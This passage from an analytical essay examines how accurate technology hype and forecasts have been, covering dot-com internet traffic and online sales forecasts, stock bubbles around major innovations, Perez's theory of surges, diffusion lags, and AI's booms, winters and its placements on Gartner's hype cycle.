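The claim was true for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when traffic did double every three or four months, but people went on quoting the rate after growth had slowed. Odlyzko showed that simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17 million times. Even with 500 million people online, each would have needed to receive about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits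 a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

Most internet providers kept their traffic figures private, so Odlyzko's estimate relied partly on indirect evidence. RHK, a telecommunications consultancy, put growth at about 200 per cent a year, double his figure. But doubling every 100 days means growth of more than 1,100 per cent a year, and no plausible correction would raise his estimate that far.

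Odlyzko had complete records for the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic from the United States grew about twentyfold (88 per cent a year), while the link's capacity grew about a hundredfold (165 per cent a year). When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in December 1998, traffic rose only briefly above its usual trend. Odlyzko thought capacity was outgrowing traffic elsewhere too, the opposite of what Crowe had told analysts.

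Amara's law doesn't describe this mistake very well, because the law is about forecasts and people were wrong about the present. They were right that the internet was growing unusually fast. Traffic on telephone networks was growing by about 10 per cent a year, and no earlier communications service had matched the internet's growth. An investor who knew the correct figure for internet traffic would still have expected a revolution in communications, but would have had much less reason to think fibre was about to run out.

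### How good were the forecasts of online sales?

Forrester, an American market research firm, published a new five-year forecast of US online shopping in each of the last three years of the boom. InternetNews reported the 1998 forecast in *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003*. Forrester published the next two in *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* (1999) and *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales* (2000). The Commerce Department's second report, *The Emerging Digital Economy II* (Henry, Cooke and colleagues, June 1999), contains earlier and rival forecasts.

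How accurate these forecasts were depends on whether online retail includes travel. The US Census Bureau's quarterly figures, available in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database as *E-Commerce Retail Sales*, leave out travel bookings. Forrester's 1998 forecast included nearly $30 billion of travel, and Business 2.0 lists travel among the categories behind the $184 billion forecast. The fairest comparison is therefore with the later totals in Forrester (2005) and Forrester (2006), which include travel.

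| Forecast | Target year | Predicted sales | Census Bureau, without travel | Forrester's later count, with travel | Year the Census figure reached the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private analysts, 1997 | 2000 | $7bn | $27bn | – | Before 2000 |
| Private analysts, 1999 | 2002 | $40–80bn | $44bn | – | 2002 (low end), 2005 (high end) |
| Forrester, 1998 | 2003 | $108bn | $56bn | $114bn | 2006 |
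| Forrester, 1999 | 2004 | $184bn | $70bn | $141bn | 2011 |
| Forrester, 2000 | 2005 | $269bn | $89bn | $176bn | 2014 |

By Forrester's own count, the 1998 forecast was about 5 per cent too low, the 1999 forecast 30 per cent too high, and the 2000 forecast just over 50 per cent too high. The 1998 forecast left out cars, which the later count includes, so it was probably slightly less accurate than that figure suggests. All three forecasts were for five years ahead, so the horizon can't explain why they got worse. Forecasters seem to have started too cautious, then overcorrected when sales beat their early numbers. In 1998, sales had already passed the $7 billion that analysts had expected for 2000.

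Forrester's forecasts for 2003 show the same change, becoming less accurate as the year approached. In 1998 it expected sales of $108 billion. By 2000 it expected $154 billion from personal computers alone, about a third more than the eventual total.

The length of the delay also depends on which sales are counted. Sales including travel probably passed $184 billion in 2006, two years late, while the Census figure passed it in 2011, seven years late.

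Online shopping kept growing while share prices collapsed. The Census figure rose by 23 per cent in 2001 and 30 per cent in 2002. FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* shows the online share of retail growing from 1.0 per cent in late 2000 to 1.5 per cent in late 2002.

Forrester's forecast for trade between businesses can't be compared directly with the official figures, because they include many orders that it left out. Redmond Channel Partner's *Forrester* (1998) reports the forecast that this trade would grow from $43 billion in 1998 to $1.3 trillion in 2003. The Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004* puts the 2003 figure higher, at $1.6 trillion, but includes orders sent by *electronic data interchange* (EDI), a way for companies to exchange standard documents by computer that is older than the web. Forrester can't have counted most of these orders. On the bureau's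 growth rates, manufacturers alone shipped about $750 billion of electronically ordered goods in 2000, which is far too much to have grown from $43 billion in two years.

EDI accounted for 85 per cent of wholesalers' electronic sales in 2003. If manufacturers used it as heavily, trade outside EDI came to about $240 billion, less than a fifth of Forrester's forecast. Internet trade was probably higher than that, since some EDI had moved to the internet. In early 1998 forecasters had expected $300 billion by 2002. That was probably closer than the higher forecasts that followed, but a year later most forecasters considered it too low, according to Henry and colleagues.

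### Did anyone underestimate the long run?

Some forecasts made several years ahead were very accurate. Margherio and colleagues wrote in 1998, when about 100 million people were online, that some experts expected one billion by 2005. The number reached 171 million in May 1999, and *Digital Economy 2000* (2000) estimated 304 million for 2000. Growth continued through the crash, and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that about one billion people were online in 2005.

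The 1998 report also predicted that personal computers would handle 100,000 million instructions a second by 2012, and the faster desktop processors of that year reached roughly that speed. But its prediction that several hundred satellites would bring fast internet access to people everywhere on Earth by 2002 was much too early. SpaceX's Starlink, the first service of that kind, opened to customers almost two decades later.

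The most ambitious long-range forecast of the period was the "long boom", the idea that information technology would take the economy to new heights over the next quarter-century. The American economy did reach new heights by 2023, but it grew more slowly on average than it had in the 1990s, so on this measure people expected too much in the long run as well.

Forecasters remained optimistic after the crash. In 2004 Forrester predicted that online sales would reach $316 billion in 2010. The Census figure for that year was $167 billion, but it excluded travel, which Forrester's forecast seems to have included. Travel bookings would have had to nearly triple from their 2004 level to make up the difference.

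Whether people underestimated online shopping over a still longer period depends on how one extends their forecasts. Forrester's 1999 forecast rose from $20 billion that year to $184 billion in 2004, or by about $33 billion a year. Actual sales overtook a straight-line extension of that forecast in 2020, after 21 years, which fits Amara's law. The pandemic closed shops that year, and the Census Bureau (2020) put the online share of retail at 16.1 per cent that spring. But the forecast also implies growth of 56 per cent a year. At that rate, sales would have reached $2.6 trillion by 2010, about twice their actual level in 2025, so actual sales have not yet overtaken the forecast when it is extended this way.

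Forecasters did much worse at predicting what people would use the internet for. In 2000 Forrester forecast $269 billion in online sales for 2005, with $246 billion coming through personal computers. It expected interactive television to play a "supporting role" and mobile devices to make "rare cameo appearances". Margherio and colleagues thought that many Americans would soon go online through their televisions. They named four sources of growth for the digital economy: building the network, trade between businesses, digital delivery of products such as music and software, and online shopping. They expected digital delivery to become the largest and most visible, which was a good guess. But none of the four describes social media or a search engine funded by advertising, and Apple did not release the iPhone until 2007.

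This is the best evidence from the dot-com years for the second half of Amara's law, though it is evidence only that forecasters failed to imagine particular uses. Some uses they did imagine, such as shopping through interactive television, never had much success.

### Which companies would win?

An investor who had predicted online sales perfectly could still have lost almost everything by choosing the wrong company. Amazon, which had no shops, came to dominate American online retail. Forrester had predicted in 1999 that the winners would be well-known merchants with a strong physical business and a good website, and Gartner similarly expected "brick and click" companies to succeed after learning from others' mistakes. These predictions were sensible, and Walmart eventually built a very large online business.

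Even investors who picked Amazon in December 1999 paid far too much, though they were right about the technology and the firm. Its shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value by the autumn of 2001 and didn't pass their 1999 high until late 2009. Over that decade, online retail sales grew every year except 2008–09, when they were roughly flat.

People tend to overestimate how many dot-coms failed. strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* reports that most people guess around 90 per cent. Yet of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for trade between businesses, 55 per cent stayed active for at least two years after the Nasdaq's low. A firm can keep a website running without ever repaying its investors, but the survival rate does suggest that a large fall in share prices is a poor guide to how many companies will disappear.

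### Did the internet make the economy more productive?

American output per hour grew by roughly 1.5 per cent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by about 3 per cent a year until 2004, before slowing to around its old rate. The faster growth began with the boom and continued well after share prices crashed.

How much of this was due to the internet is still disputed. Henry and colleagues calculated that companies making computers, software and communications equipment, or providing related services, accounted for 35 per cent of economic growth from 1995 to 1998 but made up only 8 per cent of the economy. From 1990 to 1997, output per worker grew by 10.4 per cent a year in those industries and by 0.5 per cent everywhere else. On these figures, the country was becoming very good at making information technology but had gained little from using it. Output in services is hard to measure,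 though, so the 0.5 per cent figure may be too low.

The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that the later acceleration was just as narrow. Outside durable goods manufacturing, which includes computers, he found no improvement beyond what a booming economy normally brings. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve also counted the benefit to firms that bought computers and software, and attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to information technology.

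After the crash, firms cut their spending on technology, yet productivity kept growing quickly. They may have been learning to use what they had bought during the boom, which would fit the slow reorganisation that Greenstein describes. They may also have been cutting staff to restore their profits. These estimates cover all information technology, not just the internet. Online shopping can't have contributed much directly, since it was only 2 per cent of retail sales in 2004.

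### Gartner's forecast of the bust

The Gartner colleague whom Fenn credits with predicting the dot-com bust was Alexander Drobik, a vice president who followed e-business. E-Commerce Times' *Years of E-Commerce Boom Or Multi-Year Slump?* describes the study Gartner presented in Cannes in 1999, which predicted that the boom would peak in 2000, a slump would last from 2001 to 2004, and a slow recovery would follow. In November 1999, Chase's *Blinded by the hype 3* reported that Drobik expected e-business to be back on track by 2004, and that he thought people would drop the "e" by 2006 because e-business would be an ordinary way of working.

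This was a good forecast, because the peak and the slump came when Gartner's Drobik had said they would. But he was predicting that companies would become disillusioned with their internet projects, not that share prices would fall. It would have been wrong as a forecast of internet use, because online sales grew throughout the slump.

Gartner's other forecasts make the success less impressive. In *Israel's GartnerGroup Announces Its Internet Forecast* (Run, 1999), another Gartner vice president predicts that organisations will put $3 trillion into business, trade and work over the internet by 2002. Techdirt's *95% to 98% of Dot Coms to Fail* noted in April 2000 that Gartner was predicting that nearly all dot-coms would fail within two years, a few weeks after forecasting $7 trillion of online trade between businesses by 2004. A firm that publishes both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts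 will often have one that came true. Judging the hype cycle by its record would require counting all the dated predictions Gartner made with it, including the forgotten ones.

Drobik's success also depended on knowing where e-business was on the curve in 1999, which he could not learn from the curve itself. The E-Commerce Times writer thought the predicted sequence was exactly right, but placed it between 1992 and 2002 instead of 1998 and 2008. On that reading, the slump was already over and companies were rebuilding, but the Nasdaq did not peak until a few months later.

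## How often does hype come before lasting change, and how long is the wait?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often a hyped technology goes on to change the economy, because most researchers have started from lists of technologies that mattered. Perhaps three-quarters of those technologies had a boom and crash in share prices, but you can't use that share to estimate the odds that a technology now in a boom will succeed. Countries adopted the technologies that did spread about 40 years after their invention on average, though the average for a single technology ranges from 2 years to more than a century.

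### Why railways and the internet don't make a rule

Railways and the internet both had a boom and a crash, and both still changed daily life, so a crash doesn't prove that a technology has failed. People often go further and treat the crash as a stage on the way to success, but two cases are too few to establish that.

EconoFact points out that earlier waves of technological change went through busts "even if innovations ultimately became foundational technologies", but a list of foundational technologies can't include a boom that led nowhere. Railways and the internet also come to mind first because they mattered so much, and eras aren't named after booms that left little behind. In Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, the business scholar David Kirsch says that the railway and internet booms came to define their periods.

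Some heavily promoted technologies fell far short of long-range forecasts. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have more than 3,500 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000. In 2000 it had about 350 gigawatts, which still supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity. Capacity today is only about 400 gigawatts.

Supersonic passenger flight did worse. In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. The Soviet rival, the Tu-144, carried passengers for less than a year.

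The best-known prediction about hydrogen was more cautious. In January 2003, President George W. Bush said that the first car driven by a child born that day could be powered by hydrogen. That child could drive in 2019, and by then Californians could buy a hydrogen car. But only about 8,000 had been sold or leased in the United States, which has more than 250 million vehicles.

All three technologies reached their capability dates. For 27 years, Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. But the technologies cost too much, or needed too much new infrastructure, to have the effect people had forecast. These cases were chosen because they failed, so they are no better as a base rate than the two chosen for their success. They do show that a working technology with enthusiastic backers can still disappoint people decades later.

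### The hype cycle as an excuse

People who promote a struggling technology have a reason to prefer the successful examples. David Gerard, a system administrator who writes critically about cryptocurrency, complains that Bitcoin and blockchain promoters regularly cite Gartner's chart when prices fall or projects fail. They argue that if the technology is in the trough, the slope of enlightenment must come next. They compare Bitcoin with the early internet for the same purpose.

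Gerard objects that the trough is the worst time to make this argument. A technology in the trough has lost its publicity and not yet proved useful, so nobody has evidence that it will recover. The chart can't provide that evidence, because a technology about to recover and one about to disappear would be at the same point on it.

He also traces the curve to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, which predates Fenn's 1995 note. Fosdick observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology becomes useful to a company's computing department. He didn't assume that usefulness would always follow, and he advised looking for users who could say from experience that the technology had worked for them.

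### How many major innovations had bubbles?

Listing innovations by a fixed rule and then checking which had bubbles is better than collecting famous cases. In their 2019 book *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch did this for 58 innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. They took the original 58 from earlier research on long waves of economic growth.

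They call any large rise and fall in share prices a "boom and bust". It counts as a *bubble* only if a recognisable story about the technology drew in many inexperienced investors. They argue that a bubble is more likely when nobody knows which firms or business models will make money. Investors also need to be able to buy shares in a "pure play", a company whose fortunes depend on the one technology.

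Booms and busts varied widely between technologies. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch found smaller booms and busts in television and the telephone, and no speculation in insulin, which saved the lives of many children. Lasers and polyester had no boom and bust either.

The same technology could have a bubble in one city and not in another. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with electric arc lamps in 1879. Wealthy local businessmen who knew him funded his company, and its shares hardly traded. In London, where small investors could buy shares and pay for them two weeks later, electrical companies with a total of £9 million in authorised capital registered in the first five months of 1882. That May, shares in the British company set up to sell Brush's system lost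 £600,000 in value in three days. Since the lamps were the same in both cities, the bubble was evidence of how Londoners could invest rather than of how important electric light would be.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examines 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. In 73 per cent of cases, or about 37 innovations, the share price of the firms behind them rose and fell rapidly. These bubbles were larger for more radical innovations and for those that attracted more public attention. Goldfarb and Kirsch would probably count fewer bubbles on the same list, since their definition also requires inexperienced investors and a story.

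Shareholders who bought into these firms at the start of a bubble and held until the end earned more, on average, than a standard benchmark would predict. But nobody knows at the time that a bubble is starting, and someone who bought near the peak would have done much worse.

Both samples leave out most technologies that were hyped and then disappointed. Goldfarb and Kirsch include at least one, the rotary Wankel engine, but they started with innovations that other scholars had judged important, and Sorescu and colleagues also chose major innovations. The samples can therefore help estimate how often important technologies have bubbles, but a forecaster watching a bubble needs to know how often technologies with bubbles turn out to be important.

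These two numbers can be very different. Suppose that, besides the 37 successful innovations with bubbles, another 37 had bubbles and failed. An innovation with a bubble would then have a 50 per cent chance of success. If 333 had failed, the chance would be 10 per cent. The 73 per cent figure would be the same in both cases because the sample excludes failures.

Samples based on share prices also miss booms in technologies that belong to a private company or to one division of a conglomerate, because these have no publicly traded shares of their own for investors to bid up. Issues in Science and Technology's *What's Behind Technological Hype?* noted in 2019 that start-ups were staying private about twice as long as they had during the dot-com bubble, so such samples probably miss more booms than they used to.

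Another difficulty is that the book's method relies on hindsight. Kirsch told Federal News Network that it looks back over a moving window of seven years, which investors can't do during a boom. He and Goldfarb also found cases where their model predicted a bubble and none appeared. Television shares, for example, rose steeply, but Kirsch recalled no matching fall.

Nobody has measured what share of hyped technologies go on to change the economy as much as railways did. The closest figure is The Economist's estimate that about four in ten technologies recover from the trough. A strength of this estimate is that it starts from technologies Gartner listed before anyone knew how they would turn out. However, "recovery" here means widespread use, which is a much lower standard, so the share that change the economy as much as railways did must be far smaller.

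### Perez's theory of booms and golden ages

The most influential argument that crashes lead to lasting change comes from Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan-British economist. In her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, she argues that the economy has gone through five great surges since the Industrial Revolution, each lasting roughly half a century. A surge unfolds in this order:

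1. A cheap new technology appears, and a few entrepreneurs make large profits from it.
2. Investors rush in. They pay for many experiments and for more infrastructure than anyone yet needs, and share prices lose touch with what companies earn.
3. The boom ends in a crash, often followed by a recession. During this *turning point*, governments change the rules for finance and business.
4. Companies spread the technology through the rest of the economy, using the infrastructure that investors paid for. Perez calls the early part of this period a golden age.

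She calls the years before the crash *installation* and the years after it *deployment*. Her dates are as follows:

| Surge | Start | Height of the boom | Turning point | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton mills and canals | 1771 | Late 1780s to early 1790s | 1793–97 | 1798–1829 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1840s | 1848–50 | 1850–73 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1884–93 | 1893–95 | 1895–1918 |
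| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1920–29 | 1929–43 in the US | 1943–74 |
| Computers and telecommunications | 1971 | 1987–2001 | From 2001 | Still to come in 2002 |

If Perez's theory is right, a crash serves a purpose, because investors as a group overpay for canals, railways or optical fibre that everyone else then inherits. The theory would also give forecasters a date to work with, because in each of her first four surges the turning point began 18 to 22 years after the surge started.

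The most serious objection is that Perez fitted the dates after the event. She knew when the large crashes had happened and when growth was strong, and she could choose the starting points and the length of each phase to match. Her turning points last from two to fourteen years. The fifth surge was the first real test of her theory, which has done poorly so far. Her book's introduction treats the dot-com crash as the turning point, so a golden age should have followed. But Stratechery reports that she later extended the turning point to include the financial crisis of 2008. In March 2019 she wrote that she saw the present as equivalent to the 1930s, with two frenzies so far and no golden age. By then the turning point had lasted 18 years and could presumably last longer, so the theory offers little help in dating what comes next.

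The earlier surges also fit less neatly than the table suggests. By Perez's dates, Britain's railway mania of the 1860s came in the middle of deployment, when investors should have calmed down according to her theory.

Crashes don't always help a technology spread. After the bust of 1882, Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law restricting electric lighting. Goldfarb and Kirsch say that London remained dark well into the 1890s, while Paris and New York had electric light.

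Perez selected her five surges because they transformed the economy, so they can't show how often a boom leads to transformation. She also makes the crash part of her explanation without comparing these surges with similar technologies that spread without a crash. Her account of how booms pay for infrastructure is still plausible, and the railway and dot-com cases support it.

### Why factories waited for electricity

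The electric motor is the standard example of a long wait. The economic historian Paul David made the example famous in 1990, when people were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories distributed power. A nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned iron shafts running the length of each ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, no matter how many machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop work throughout the building.

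A manufacturer probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. By 1889 the electric motors in American factories had a capacity of just over 15,000 horsepower, about 0.25 per cent of the power that drove the factories' machines. Most early buyers replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

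Manufacturers then began giving each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. This last arrangement, called *unit drive*, removed the need for overhead shafts, so factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings with machines placed in the order the work moved.

The large improvement in manufacturing productivity began around 1919, about 36 years after the first electric drive. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that electricity supplied just over half of manufacturing power in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. By Devine's figures, output per hour in manufacturing rose by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 per cent over the next ten years.

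Firms were slow to adopt unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, because their existing factories still worked and it didn't pay to knock them down. Power from central stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, once utilities had built larger plants and wider networks. When firms invested heavily in new buildings in the 1920s, they could design them around unit drive.

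David and Wright warn against attributing all of the faster productivity growth to the electric motor. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. Ford's moving assembly line was spreading at the same time. But electricity was very probably a large part of the explanation, because productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing, and industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital.

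These dates are another difficulty for Perez. She dates the deployment of electricity from 1895 to 1918, but its largest measured benefit to American factories came in the 1920s, during the boom of her next surge. She could attribute the 1920s gains to mass production, but David and Wright's account suggests that they can't be cleanly separated from electrification.

### How long do technologies take to spread?

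The electric motor example covers one successful technology in one country, but Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, measured 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. Their *adoption lag* is roughly the time between a technology's invention and the year a country began to use it. They don't observe that year directly. They estimate it from how quickly growth in use slows, since use usually grows fast at first and then more slowly.

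They measure the adoption lag for steamships and motor ships from the first American steamboat patent in 1788. They estimate a lag of 25 years for the United States (1813), 113 years for Japan (1901) and 171 years for Nigeria (1959).

In the earlier version of Comin and Hobijn (2010), the average lag across all technologies and countries was 47 years and the median was 35. The standard deviation was 39 years, nearly as large as the average. Differences between technologies explained about three times as much of this variation as differences between countries. The published version gives an average lag of 45 years.

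The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has also shortened, by 4.3 years for every ten years later the technology was invented. The trend was almost as steep before 1950 as after, so it began long before computers. It can't continue at that rate forever, because lags can't fall below zero.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. It covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table shows some of its results. The last column leaves out the fastest tenth and the slowest tenth of countries.

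| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years | Range for the middle 80% of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 32 to 180 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 17 to 122 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1 to 92 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 to 65 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 19 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 13 to 33 |
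| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

(A negative lag is an estimation error, since no country can adopt a technology before its invention.)

Rich countries have always been faster, so the worldwide average overstates the delay for them. On the trend line Fink and colleagues fitted to advanced economies, the typical lag falls from about 39 years for a technology invented in 1820 to 20 years for one invented in 1920 and 11 for one invented in 2009. But the year of invention explains only about a fifth of the variation in those countries, so knowing that a technology is recent narrows the range of likely lags only slightly.

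Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the start dates researchers choose. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954 but 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, after engineers had spent years developing it. They date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although electric cars were on American roads before 1900. Counting from the 1890s would add about 80 years to the average lag of 37 years. 4G also upgraded existing networks, so it needed much less new infrastructure than the first railways did.

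The other problem is that recent technologies are too new to show long lags. With data ending in 2023, nobody could observe a lag of more than 14 years for 4G, and the average leaves out countries that hadn't yet adopted it. This bias makes the very short lags at the bottom of the table less impressive. It can't explain the whole trend, though, because lags were already shrinking among technologies invented before 1950, which have had plenty of time to reach slow countries.

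Both studies also leave out technologies that never caught on. Fink and colleagues chose technologies that rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Their average wait of 41 years therefore applies only to technologies that succeed, and a forecaster would first need to estimate a new technology's chance of success before using it.

Even when a technology succeeds, it may be adopted long before it has any large effect. Developing countries use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as advanced economies do. American factories began using electric drive in 1883, just a year after the date Fink and colleagues give for the invention of electricity, but their large gains in output per hour came after 1919.

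## Has artificial intelligence followed the hype cycle?

Some AI technologies have followed the hype cycle, but AI as a whole has not. Enthusiasm for the field has boomed and crashed twice since the 1950s and is now booming for a third time, while Gartner's curve has only one crash. In 2024 and 2025 generative AI, which produces text, images and code, improved greatly, and more businesses began to use it. Many people said at the time that it had entered the trough of disillusionment, and company executives were in fact disappointed with it.

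### Two booms and two winters

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Governments funded such ambitions. From 1963 the American defence research agency now known as DARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2 million to $3 million a year for a computing project that included its AI group.

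A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. In 1996 a computer proved the Robbins conjecture, a fairly obscure question in algebra, which may count as the predicted theorem. If "important" means famous, that prediction took much longer to come true.

The sponsors lost patience long before then. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. After about $20 million of spending, support for it largely ended. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, who concluded that no part of the field had yet achieved the impact its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search as problems get larger. Because of it, a program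 that solves a toy problem can't solve a real one in practice. The British government then ended support for AI at all but a few universities, and DARPA did not renew a speech-recognition programme worth about $3 million a year. This was the first *AI winter*, a period in which funding for AI research and interest in it fell sharply.

The second boom came in the 1980s with *expert systems*, programs that apply rules drawn from the knowledge of human specialists. XCON, the best known, checked customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Japan began a ten-year project in 1982 and spent more than 50 billion yen on it. Britain responded with a £350 million programme and DARPA with one that cost about $1 billion over a decade, though both programmes also funded chips and other computing research. Companies'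 spending on AI grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Expert systems could not learn, so somebody had to rewrite their rules whenever the business changed. Many of them ran on specialised computers, and the market for those collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become just as good and much cheaper. DARPA cut its AI funding around the same time, and the second winter lasted into the 1990s.

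Linden and Fenn had seen both crashes when they called AI a "phoenix" in 2003. They noted that phoenix technologies usually move very slowly and face basic problems of method. They also thought AI inspired a science-fiction fascination that far exceeded what it could do, and that a few prominent articles could set off another round of enthusiasm.

The third boom started in 2012, when a *neural network* won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Researchers call the use of networks with many layers *deep learning*. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But in 2025 American training programmes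 offered a record number of radiology places.

No third winter has followed so far, though one seemed plausible in late 2022. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI fell by about a quarter that year, to $92 billion, the first fall in a decade. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

This history is weaker evidence for recovery than it seems. Interest in AI came back after the second winter, but expert systems did not, and someone who bought shares in an expert-system company in 1986 and waited for the slope of enlightenment would have lost their money. Linden and Fenn thought expert systems might re-emerge from their niches. Instead, neural networks, a rival technique that had been out of favour for much of the previous forty years, became what most people meant by AI.

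### Where Gartner has placed AI

Gartner publishes one hype cycle for emerging technologies in general and another for AI. Since 2020 it has added separate charts for generative AI and for *agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The table combines placements from these charts, and the times are Gartner's estimates of how long each technology will take to reach mainstream use.

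| Year | Deep learning, generative AI and agents | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Deep learning absent from the emerging-technologies chart | Added at the innovation trigger, more than 10 years |
| 2017 | Deep learning just crossing the peak, 2–5 years | More than 10 years |
| 2018 | Deep neural networks, 2–5 years | On the chart |
| 2020 | Generative AI added | – |
| 2022 | Generative AI dropped from the emerging-technologies chart | – |
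| 2023 | Generative AI at the peak, 2–5 years | "Currently hypothetical" |
| 2024 | Generative AI past the peak, 2–5 years | More than 10 years |
| 2025 | Generative AI in the trough, agents at or near the peak | More than 10 years |
| 2026 | Agents at the peak, generative AI applications on the slope | Absent from Gartner's article about the AI chart |

Gartner was late to several of the technologies that mattered most. Analytics India Magazine (2016) was surprised to find deep learning missing from that year's chart, four years after the photograph contest. A year later Gartner (2017) described it as already "just crossing the peak". Generative AI first appeared on the AI chart in 2020 (Goasduff, *2 Megatrends Dominate the Gartner Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2020*, 2020). Gartner then dropped it from the 2022 emerging-technologies chart, a few months before ChatGPT came out.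 By August 2023 it was back, at the peak (Perri, *What's New in Artificial Intelligence from the 2023 Gartner Hype Cycle*, 2023). *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (BigDATAwire, 2025) reports that agents similarly joined the chart just short of the peak.

Gartner had charted related technologies earlier, including machine learning in 2016 and "multiagent systems" in 2024. But the emerging-technologies chart is meant to help firms get their timing right, and clients who relied on it would have had little warning of the three largest AI booms of the past decade, because each technology was near the top of the curve when it appeared or reappeared.

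The firm did better with a broader forecast. Gartner (2016) predicted that "smart machine" technologies would be the most disruptive class of technologies over the next ten years, and in 2017 it made the same prediction for AI. This was a good choice over candidates such as virtual reality, 4D printing and blockchain, although Gartner did not say how to measure disruption. It expected AI to change business a great deal within ten years, but AGI to take longer.

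### What does "more than ten years" predict?

AGI joined Gartner's emerging-technologies chart in 2016 as "general-purpose machine intelligence", rated more than ten years from the plateau (The Digital Speaker, *Why the 2016 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies is all about Data*, 2016). City AM's *Gartner Hype Cycle 2017* (2017) reports that general AI was still more than a decade away a year later. Gartner (2018) listed AGI among the technologies that would help make AI available to everyone. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) again rated AGI more than ten years from the plateau and called it "embryonic". Spotlight AR (2025) reports the same rating and label for 2025. Gartner's October 2026 article on its latest AI chart does not mention AGI.

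Taken literally, the 2016 rating was a forecast that AGI would not be in mainstream use before August 2026. That date has passed and the forecast was right, but so far a forecast that AGI would never arrive would have been right too. A rating of "more than ten years" sets an earliest date and no latest one, so only an early arrival can prove it wrong. The earliest date has also moved nine years later in nine years, from 2026 in the first rating to 2034 in the 2024 rating and 2035 in the 2025 rating.

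This doesn't necessarily mean that Gartner's analysts kept postponing AGI. Suppose three analysts rate it in 2016 and again in 2025:

- The first expects AGI to be in mainstream use in 2040 and never changes her mind.
- The second expects 2080 at first, but by 2025 he has moved his date to 2036.
- The third always expects it to take another twenty years, so her date moves from 2036 to 2045.

All three would choose "more than ten years" both times, even though the second analyst has brought his date forward by 44 years. The rating also doesn't show how confident an analyst is. One who gives AGI a 40 per cent chance of reaching the mainstream within ten years could pick the same rating as one who gives it 1 per cent.

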